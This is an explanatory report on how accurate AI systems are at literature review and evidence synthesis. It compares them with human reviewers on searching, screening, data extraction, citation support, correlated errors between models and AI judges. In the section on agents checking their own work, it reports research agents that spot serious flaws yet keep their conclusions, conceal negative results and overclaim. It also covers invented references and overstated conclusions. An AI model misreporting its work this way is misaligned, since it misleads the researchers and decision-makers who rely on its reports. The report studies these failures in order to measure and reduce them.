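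Outsiders have had little chance to check the system. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the developers had not released it to the public as of 2026, so the page's compiler could not assess it. The problem is wider than one system. In the survey *Large language models for systematic reviews*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found that reports of good performance were common but safeguards that outsiders could verify were rare. One such safeguard is evidence that the model had not memorised the test reviews. Cao is also a co-author of that survey.

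Other tests of screening have been less encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and a specialised program rank abstracts by how likely Cochrane's reviewers were to include the studies. Both ranked some included studies low, and Sung and colleagues concluded that people still need to read every abstract. By contrast, *Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* reports that an AI-assisted method matched or outperformed people across more than 30,000 data points.

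### Answers that experts preferred

OpenScholar answers scientific questions in a few paragraphs with citations. It retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing, and then checks the citations. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, compared its answers with human ones on 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the human answers, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen experts, including those 12, then chose the answer they preferred, though nobody judged a question they had written.

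| System | Preferred the AI answer | Tie | Preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenScholar with a small open model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |

The first and last rows use the same language model, so the improvement from 32% to 70% must come from the searching and revising around it. People who cannot afford the strongest model could therefore get better results by improving those steps.

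The AI answers were much longer than the human ones. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for two versions of OpenScholar and 424 for the people. Asai and colleagues tested whether length explained the preference by having GPT-4o cut 50 of the AI answers to about 333 words. Experts liked the shortened answers at least as much as the human ones in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length versions, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

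A bigger limitation is that the experts' preferences don't measure accuracy. The experts spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, but reading a 1,447-word answer and a 424-word one at 240 words a minute takes nearly eight, which leaves no time to open the cited papers. Of the 59 written explanations from experts that Asai and colleagues examined, 29% mentioned coverage as a reason for the choice and only 9% mentioned citations. Some experts complained that the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less relevant than better-known work.

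An AI answer can cover more than a human one and still overstate its sources, so this test does not contradict AI systems' poor scores on SciConBench. The human writers also had only an hour, far less than a systematic review takes. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, and Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) says the tool may need further improvement. Asai and colleagues say they do not claim that such systems can fully automate research synthesis.

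### Accuracy by type of statement

Edison Scientific's Kosmos analyses a dataset and reads the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the sources Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4% accurate overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of statement.

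| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The last row covers only 19 statements, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretation and the other two types is still unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01 if each statement is treated as independent). It also fits the evaluators' comment that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos often confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

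Most readers want a synthesis for its interpretation, and the overall accuracy figure of 79.4% overstates how reliable that part is. Each of the three or four discoveries in a typical run rests on about 25 claims. At the overall rate, about five of those claims would be wrong, and the report would not indicate which ones. Scientists also misinterpret their data, but the test did not include 19 interpretive statements by people for the evaluators to check in the same way.

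Mitchener and colleagues also estimate that one Kosmos run does about four months of expert work. They assumed that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, then multiplied these times by the 1,500 papers and 166 analyses in an average run. This estimate measures how much Kosmos reads and computes, but a scientist might have answered the same question with 50 well-chosen papers. Seven academic groups that had worked with Kosmos estimated that they would have needed longer, 6.1 months on average, to reach its findings.

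*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside audit, tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer against random sets of genes. If random genes predict an outcome as well as the genes Kosmos picked, Kosmos has not found anything.

One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, the correlation was negative (−0.40), and 76% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. Another hypothesis named two genes as predictors. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.4% of random genes matched, but the other gene did not stand out. The last hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return. These genes beat 98% of random sets on one measure but did not stand out on another.

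Nusrat and Nusrat count this as one supported finding, one uncertain and one false. Counting the two predictor genes separately gives one supported claim out of four. The audit is too small to estimate an error rate, and it reused the datasets that Kosmos had analysed, so even CDO1 still needs confirmation in new data. It is useful mainly for showing how easily a fluent explanation can hide the fact that a result is based on four data points.

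### Two researchers and one question

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison closest to everyday policy work. In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, had two junior researchers separately review how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Both had the same briefing, criteria and templates. One worked without AI, and the other used Elicit, Consensus, Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4. Newer versions have since replaced all four tools.

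| Phase | Without AI (hours) | With AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesising the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted researcher had a draft after 63.5 hours, 36% sooner than the other researcher, but officials judged that draft weaker. Reviewers found its writing stilted and repetitive, and said it presented studies one at a time instead of connecting them. The extra revision reduced the overall saving to 23%, so measuring only the time to a first draft would have overestimated the benefit by half.

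Egan and colleagues judged the two final reports to be similar in quality. Each report named six ways in which new technology affects growth, and the researchers classed four of the six as similar. That classification was generous in at least one case, where the two findings could lead a minister to quite different policies. Under "cost barriers", the human-only report said that larger firms find it easier to absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted report said that new technology can lower fixed costs, particularly for smaller firms.

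The reports also relied on mostly different evidence. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, but only four appeared in both. The AI-assisted list had more studies about the UK (11 against four) and more from before 2010 (eight against one), so it fitted the question's location better but its time period less well. The first pages of results for the same query in Google Scholar and Elicit had no papers in common.

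It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to AI. Two people working without it might also have chosen different studies, since the topic was broad and they had only a couple of weeks to search. A fairer design would have had several researchers in each group. The officials and senior staff who judged the drafts also knew which one had involved AI, and some said knowing this made them more suspicious.

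During the AI-assisted review, Claude wrongly said that one study did not cover the UK, because the paper mentioned the UK only in a footnote. It made more mistakes when combining many summaries than when reading one paper at a time. The researcher checked its screening decisions against the papers, so the quality of the final review depended on that checking as well as on the tools.

### Newer trials

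Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) has funded a test of Elicit on real policy questions. NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) describes the two stages. Policy staff first rated Elicit's summaries of existing evidence, and the team then used Elicit to repeat a 2025 review of how to promote physical activity among older, disadvantaged people. The work was due to finish in January 2026 and the partners held a webinar in June, but the project page gives no figures. Repeating this review is a demanding test because physical activity was the topic on which Lau and Golder found that Elicit missed the most studies.

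Cochrane is running a larger study called CESAR. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a plan to randomise AI tools across the tasks in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. For each task, the study will compare people working alone, people working with a tool, and the tool working alone. Cochrane received 48 submissions, shortlisted nine, including otto-SR, and chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

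CESAR addresses several weaknesses of the earlier tests. Its organisers will run each fully automated task ten times in a day to check whether the results are stable. They will also classify errors by whether they could lead to a wrong conclusion, and trace how the errors affect the pooled results and certainty ratings. They will drop a screening tool if it finds fewer than 80% of eligible studies, or if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below 95%. The human researchers in otto-SR's test found 81.7%, so they would almost certainly have been dropped under the second rule.

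The study also has a conflict of interest. Gartlehner discloses that his other employer, RTI International, has invested in Nested Knowledge. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in the summer of 2026 and expect the study to take six to eight months.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes in *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a 2026 opinion article in Nature, that each of the organisation's reviews has so far taken longer with AI tools than by hand, because both the tool and its operator need a lot of training before the results are reliable. By contrast, otto-SR completed 12 reviews in two days. The difference may be partly because otto-SR's developers were running a system they had built themselves on existing reviews, whereas Cochrane's teams were learning unfamiliar software while doing new work.

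Another trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, randomly assigned 465 adults in September 2025 to read summaries written with or without AI. It tested whether the AI-assisted summaries were at least nearly as easy to understand. A trial like this can't show whether the reviews themselves are right.

Researchers are relying on newer models without waiting for such results. For *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI-assisted heart imaging, an agent running Claude Opus 5 and other models searched the literature and selected from 1,415 records by title. A session of Claude Opus 5.5 then re-screened the 1,280 records the agent had not chosen and flagged 125. A second session of the same model, without access to the first one's decisions, assessed those 125 and a random 50 of the remaining 1,155.

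That is more checking than many human teams do. But even if the last session had found no mistakes among the 50, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 70 records. The two sessions may also make the same mistakes. Without a parallel review by people, nobody can say how many eligible studies the process missed.

### How much human reviews disagree

All these comparisons use human reviews as the standard, but human reviews are themselves uneven. *The problems with systematic reviews* (Uttley et al., 2023) notes that even supporters of systematic reviews criticise them for wasting research effort, varying hugely in quality, and misleading readers or serving conflicted interests.

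Expert teams can reach opposite conclusions on the same question, in which case an AI system that agrees with one team contradicts the other. In a 2015 Cochrane review, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues concluded that there was substantial evidence that giving deworming drugs to all children in an area does not improve their nutrition. In *Does Mass Deworming Affect Child Nutrition?* (2016), Croke, Hicks and colleagues doubled the number of trials in the analysis by adding ones that the Cochrane team had left out and calculating missing standard errors from published p-values. They found an average weight gain of 0.13 kilograms (interval 0.03 to 0.24) and argued that this was worth the low cost of the drugs.

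Reviews also go out of date. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews and found that new evidence important enough to require an update had appeared within two years for 23% of them. For 7%, that evidence already existed on the day of publication. AI has an advantage here because rerunning an automated review every month costs little, while few human teams can update theirs that often.

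Many reviews duplicate one another. Siontis and colleagues (2013), in *Overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic*, found that 67% of 73 meta-analyses from 2010 had at least one other on the same topic that was not an update. One topic had 13. A reader or AI agent can therefore often find a published review that supports a preferred answer.

Financial interests affect conclusions too. Ebrahim and colleagues (2016) examined 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants. Only one of the 54 with an author employed by the drug's manufacturer said anything negative about the drug in the abstract's conclusion, compared with 57 of the other 131. The manufacturers may have chosen to analyse their better drugs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

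AI tools don't remove this problem. Cochrane's editor-in-chief notes that private companies developed most of the tools and that few are open to inspection, so nobody can check whether a tool tends to favour trials with good results for one manufacturer. People can also have a stake in a conclusion without being paid for it. Kremer and Miguel, two members of the Croke team, had run the Kenyan trial that did most to popularise mass deworming.

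### When the answer key is wrong

If a test treats a human review as the truth, it counts every eligible study that the AI found and the reviewers missed as an AI error. Suppose that otto-SR's 114 studies included all 64 from the original Cochrane reviews. Scored against those reviews, the other 50 would be false inclusions, and otto-SR's precision would be 64/114, or 56%. But Cao and colleagues had people check the 50 studies, and the checkers judged them eligible, which suggests that the original reviews had found only 56% of the 114 eligible studies.

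More generally, if the human reviewers' omissions are unrelated to the tool's choices:

measured precision = true precision × share of eligible studies in the human review

If the estimate of 86% for human searching from Lau and Golder's data is right, even a tool that selected only eligible studies would score just 86%.

Using human entries as the answer key also understates accuracy in data extraction. In otto-SR's test, the system extracted 93.1% of the data points correctly and the people 79.7%. If their errors were independent and they never made the same one, they would agree on 0.931 × 0.797 = 74% of the entries. otto-SR would then score 74% on a test that used the human entries as its answer key, and even a perfect system would score only about 80%.

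An imperfect answer key can also make an AI system look better than it is. A model that has memorised a published review gets credit for repeating the reviewers' mistakes. A study that the original search missed lowers neither the AI's score nor the reviewers', so a screening score of 96.7% means 96.7% of the known eligible studies among the records supplied. Reviewing the discrepancies, as Cao and colleagues did, corrects many of these errors, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the system and the people both made. The judges can also be wrong. Cochrane's original reviewers might have had good reasons to exclude some of the 50 extra studies, and the fairest test would include asking them.

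### Failures side by side

The rates in the table below come from tests that used different questions, models and definitions of an error, so small differences between columns are not meaningful. Most of the AI figures come from systems at least a year old. The human figures for broad conclusions and overstated certainty describe published papers, because hardly anyone has given people the same task as the AI systems.

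| Failure | AI systems | People | Visible in the finished report? | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search misses eligible studies | 60% on average (Elicit) | 5%, probably nearer 14% | No | Ranking cut-offs for AI; gaps in the chosen databases for people |
| Screening rejects eligible studies | 3% (otto-SR) to 19% (gpt-oss-120b) | 3% (pairs) to 18% (otto-SR's test) | No | Abstracts that omit details the criteria require |
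| Extracted data are wrong | 7% (otto-SR); 4% for Elicit, with another 46% incomplete | 20% (otto-SR's test) | Only by opening the cited study | Results split by group, outcome or time |
| Summary has a broad conclusion | 31% to 89%, newer models in the 2025 test | 20% of the same abstracts; 53.5% of full papers | Only by comparing it with the source | Generic wording; conditions stated elsewhere in the paper |
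| Finding applied to an unstudied place | Not measured | Not measured, but 96% to 98% of the random-effects analyses in medical journals lacked a prediction interval | Only if the report says where the studies took place | Treating an average effect as a local one |
| Certainty overstated | 45% to 84% of paragraphs contradicted a Cochrane review, for this or other reasons | Spin in 58% of abstracts' conclusions, in trials without a significant main result | Only by checking the certainty rating or the main outcome | Ignoring weaknesses in the studies; emphasis on favourable results |
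| Interpretation is wrong | 42% of statements (Kosmos) | Not measured | Rarely, and only to an expert | Mistaking statistical significance for importance |
| References are invented | 18% (GPT-4 in 2023); rare in tools with their own database | Not measured | Yes, by looking them up | Writing from memory without a search |

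## Shared errors and the limits of checking

Readers can't see most of these errors in a finished report, so someone has to check for them. Systematic reviewers do this by having two people make each important decision separately. Using a second AI model may be a cheaper way to do the same, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two screeners each miss a share *p* of the eligible studies, and that the review loses a study only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the review loses p². If they tend to miss the same studies, it loses more:

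share lost = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two screeners' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each screener misses 10% of the studies, two independent screeners together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.6, they miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The second screener therefore finds 90% of the studies the first one missed if their errors are independent, but only 36% if the correlation is 0.6.

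When people screen studies separately, their errors seem to be close to independent. The best evidence is the randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, in which 280 volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. One person missed 13.4% of relevant studies and two people missed 2.5%, which implies a correlation of about 0.06 between their misses. The margin of error around the 2.5% allows a correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.27.

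The volunteers shared more of their mistakes when they kept irrelevant abstracts than when they rejected relevant ones, though keeping irrelevant abstracts mostly just wastes time. One person wrongly kept 20.8% of the irrelevant abstracts, and a pair kept 31.3%. If each pair kept every abstract that either member chose, the correlation between the two members' errors was about 0.36.

Two people can also make the same mistake when the material misleads them both. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a review in which pairs of screeners rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. A third person reading the same abstracts might well have rejected them too. The team recovered all 11 by checking a different source of information, the reference lists of the studies it had included.

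Adding a second screener makes screening take about two and a half times as long.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This task is similar to checking whether a source supports a claim. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies.

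Kohli also estimated how independent people are of one another on the same task, and the estimates imply a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so an error that most people share would be scored as correct.

The correlation may be higher in data extraction. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 items from eight studies of knee surgery. On 45 items, neither model was fully correct. Independent errors would have produced only about eight such items, and the correlation between the models' errors is about 0.75. The grading was strict, and some of the shared errors were minor omissions, such as a missing range or percentage. The correlation is still about 0.63 if only answers graded incorrect count as errors. The paper's abstract reports that at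 least one model was fully correct on 95% of the items, but its results table adds up to 339 of 384, or 88%.

The table applies the formula to these correlations, supposing that each reviewer misses 10%.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Two people screening abstracts | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| Two people comparing sentences | 0.08 to 0.16 | 1.7% to 2.5% |
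| Two models comparing sentences, average pair | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Two models comparing sentences, most similar pair | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracting data | 0.75 | 7.8% |

The rows come from different tasks, and nobody seems to have measured people and current models on the same abstracts. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a second model usually adds less than a second person.

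A better-known figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. This figure can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong, and the formula concerns how often that happens. The 60% still matters because two identical wrong answers look like confirmation. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

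### When several models agree

The formula for correlated studies, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), also applies to a panel of models. With a correlation of 0.39, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had been independent, that error rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

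*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

A majority vote probably helps more when no member of the panel is much better than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice law questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 judge set-ups beat every individual judge, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

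Agreement between models can also help decide which items a person should check. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract 22 details from each of 91 papers on AI and brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items, and 4.7% of these unanimous answers were wrong in meaning. If a person accepted the unanimous answers, glanced at those where three models agreed and fully reviewed the rest, the effort would fall by an estimated 59%. That estimate assumes a glance takes a fifth as long as a full review, but the team did not time either.

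The method worked worst on complex details, where synthesis needs it most. When all four models gave the same answer about a simple detail, such as publication year, it exactly matched the experts' entry 96.6% of the time. For complex details of a study's methods, the models agreed on only 21 items, and eight of those answers matched exactly. Some of the other 13 may have differed only in wording, but a boundary condition is more like these complex details than like a publication year.

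Pairs of people are also an imperfect standard. Sanlier and colleagues cite a check of 201 systematic reviews of side effects, in which 85.1% contained at least one extraction error.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use one model to grade the reports of another, because experts are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of them. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well model judges notice a known fault. They took finished reports and records of agents at work, used a model to insert a single fault into each, and had two people confirm the fault. A judge then scored the original and altered versions separately, and passed if it gave the original a higher score.

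| What the judge assessed | Best accuracy among 14 judges |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 45.7% |
| The agent's use of tools | 54.5% |
| The final report | 47.5% |

Ties counted as failures, so a judge that gave every version the same score would get 0%. These figures therefore do not mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. One altered passage in a long report may also be too small to change the overall score, but someone who relies on that score would still miss the fault.

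The judges did especially badly at verifying evidence. GPT-5.4 detected 90.9% of structural faults in tool use but only 37.0% of faults where a step was not grounded in the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge for that second kind of fault, detected 51.9%.

Scoring a report in small pieces raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging final reports from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. It clearly improved detection of omitted evidence, the fault most like a lost condition. But a judge given only pieces is worse at detecting when the whole report has drifted off topic, so a thorough check needs to score both the pieces and the whole.

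Shared errors also affect models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model were overrated, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

### Agents that check their own work

Many agents review their drafts before finishing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what these reviews achieve. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks, which included searching the literature, running analyses, writing a report and reviewing it. An AI judge with access to all the files then checked the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

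| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identified a serious flaw but kept its conclusion | 82.5% |
| The report overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The agent's review did not stop a report with critical flaws | 62.8% |
| The report omitted critical limitations | 62.2% |
| The agent left contrary evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |

The most common failure was noticing a problem and not acting on it. In one run, the agent noted that the baseline for its comparison was broken. It could have fixed the baseline with one line of code, but it left the baseline unchanged and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on it.

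An AI judge produced these labels, and it agreed well but not perfectly with experts on 50 runs (kappa 0.75). Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of failures that includes the first and third rows, because even people found them harder to label consistently. The tasks also involved more computing than a literature review does. Even if the true rates are well below these, a "limitations" paragraph is poor evidence that the agent changed its conclusion to fit those limitations. Fei and colleagues point out that the surrounding software could hold back a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim.

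Rereading a draft also achieves little without new information. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 to revise their own reports, and had another model score the results against experts' criteria. Scores rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points when the models had only the draft, which could easily be chance, and by 4.1 and 9.7 points when they also had the full text of the cited documents. The reports revised with the documents were more than twice as long as the drafts, which may account for part of the gain, but those revised without them also grew by about half and hardly improved.

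### What a citation does and does not establish

A cited source may not exist, may not support the sentence that cites it, or may support it only under conditions the sentence omits. Each of these failures needs a different check, and passing one check is little evidence that a citation will pass the next.

The easiest check is whether a source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 10 systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that 5% to 18% of the web addresses the systems cited did not open. Between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses were also missing from the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may once have been real. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of probably invented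 addresses (13.3%), while OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%.

Software can largely prevent dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool was less effective with GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

Far more citations fail because the cited page doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences from AI-written reports with the pages they cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the sentence in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

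The method may have underestimated how often citations supported the text. An AI judge assessed each case and counted uncertain ones as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also applied to all the uncited sentences before it, though a person might read it as covering only the last one.

As the limit on tool use rose from 2 to 150 actions, the share of sentences supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a reader who only clicked on them would not have noticed the decline.

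People misquote sources too, though apparently less often. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of medical papers and found that 16.9% of citations did not accurately support the text, with about half of these major errors. Human checkers judged those citations by different rules from those used for AI systems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

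The hardest thing to check is whether a claim keeps its sources' limits. Singha Roy and colleagues call the loss of these limits "smoothing". For each main conclusion in a report, one AI system searched all the cited documents for support, and another looked for exceptions, conditions and contrary results. A judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. A conclusion rated 3 or more counted as materially overstated, and one rated 4 or more as severely overstated. The table shows results for one set of 65 questions, mostly on AI research.

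| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Across the four sets of questions, the share of materially overstated conclusions ranged from about 22% to 93%. The exact figures depend on a subjective scale. Two people rated 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. One of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts that a conclusion was materially overstated. The true rates may be lower, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the large differences between systems are probably real.

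Agents repeatedly combined separate findings into a claim that no study had tested. For example, an agent might read that chlorine and filters each reduce diarrhoea, and conclude that a programme offering both will reduce it more than either alone. Each finding has a sound citation, so a check that compares one sentence with one source at a time will pass both findings, and may pass the conclusion as well.

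### People who check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Several experiments have found it in people using AI to look things up. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023), 80 online workers checked factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those with the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Showing workers arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than those using a search engine.

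*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. Adding links and citations made participants trust AI search results more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Participants who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them. Citations are meant to make checking easier, but participants seem to have partly relied on their presence instead of checking.

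Evidence on warnings is mixed. Li and Aral found that highlighting the system's confidence lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low. However, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti and colleagues, 2025) found that colour-coding doubtful passages helped shoppers spot wrong information and choose better. The results are compatible, since a warning can make people more suspicious in general and also point them to the right passage, which is the useful effect when checking a synthesis.

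Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating said to come from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading a scan is a different task from reading a report, but the result is a reason to doubt that an expert's signature guarantees a careful check.

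Knowing that AI was involved can also make people more suspicious, as it did some of the officials who judged the Behavioural Insights Team's reviews. None of these experiments asked people to find a condition missing from a long report. Finding such an omission is probably harder than spotting a false statement, because every sentence in the report may be true.

### Catching a lost condition

Agents often leave out the conditions attached to a finding because they never read them. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, typically an extract of about 585 characters in Luna's case. The team then supplied the full documents, added instructions to match each claim's strength and scope to the evidence, or did both.

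| Set-up | Luna: materially overstated | Sonnet 5: materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. Instructions alone did much less, as would be expected if the missing condition was on a page the agent had not opened. The wording of the instruction probably also matters, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that simply asking for accuracy made summaries broader.

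Sonnet 5 still overstated a quarter of its conclusions, so a person has to check the ones that matter. Luna's reports cited about eight documents each and Sonnet 5's about 22. If it takes ten minutes to find the relevant population, place, dose and duration in each document, checking one report would take about 80 minutes for Luna and 3 hours 40 minutes for Sonnet 5. Checking only the two or three conclusions behind a decision would take less time.

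| Check | Can it catch a lost condition? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing links | No | Almost none, since software does it |
| Extracting the data with a second model | Only if the form asks for the condition and the two models differ | About half an hour and $3 for eight studies |
| AI judge scoring the whole report | Unreliably | One model run |
| AI judge scoring each passage | More often, if it has the full sources | Several model runs |
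| Agent rewriting from full documents, with instructions | Often | A much longer text for the model to read |
| Person comparing conclusions with the full sources | Yes, if a cited source states the condition | One to four hours per report, on the assumption above |
| Person who knows the programme and the place | Sometimes, even if no cited source states it | Depends on finding the right person |

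A user can ask the agent for a table with one row per finding and columns for the people, place, version of the intervention, comparison group and duration, with an exact quotation from the source in each cell. A missing detail is easier to notice as a blank cell than as an omission in prose. Software can confirm that each quotation appears in the source, leaving the user to judge whether the quotations support the conclusion.

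Even this table would not have revealed the problem with chlorine dispensers in Malawi, because every entry about the trials could have been correct. To catch the error, someone had to either know that the charity's own figures on use were in doubt or test the water.

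## Relying on AI syntheses in decisions

Careful checking takes hours of skilled work, so an organisation that uses AI syntheses has to decide how much checking to pay for, and when to pay people to do the whole review instead. GiveWell and a research service for the UK Foreign Office have published accounts of using AI tools on their own questions. Less favourable evidence comes from several large consulting firms, which have published reports with invented references.

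### GiveWell's experiment

GiveWell's staff spend more than 70,000 hours a year on research, but they lack the time to "red team" their analysis of every programme they fund by searching for ways it could be wrong. Between May and September 2025, they tried using AI models for this in six grantmaking areas and published the results in January 2026.

GiveWell used ChatGPT 5 Pro's deep research feature to write a 15- to 20-page overview of the literature in each area. A model then read the overview alongside GiveWell's analysis, listed 20 to 30 possible criticisms, and kept the 15 or so it rated most novel and important. For each report, staff spent about 15 minutes on setup and an hour going through the output. GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the criticisms were useful.

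| Area | Criticisms | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
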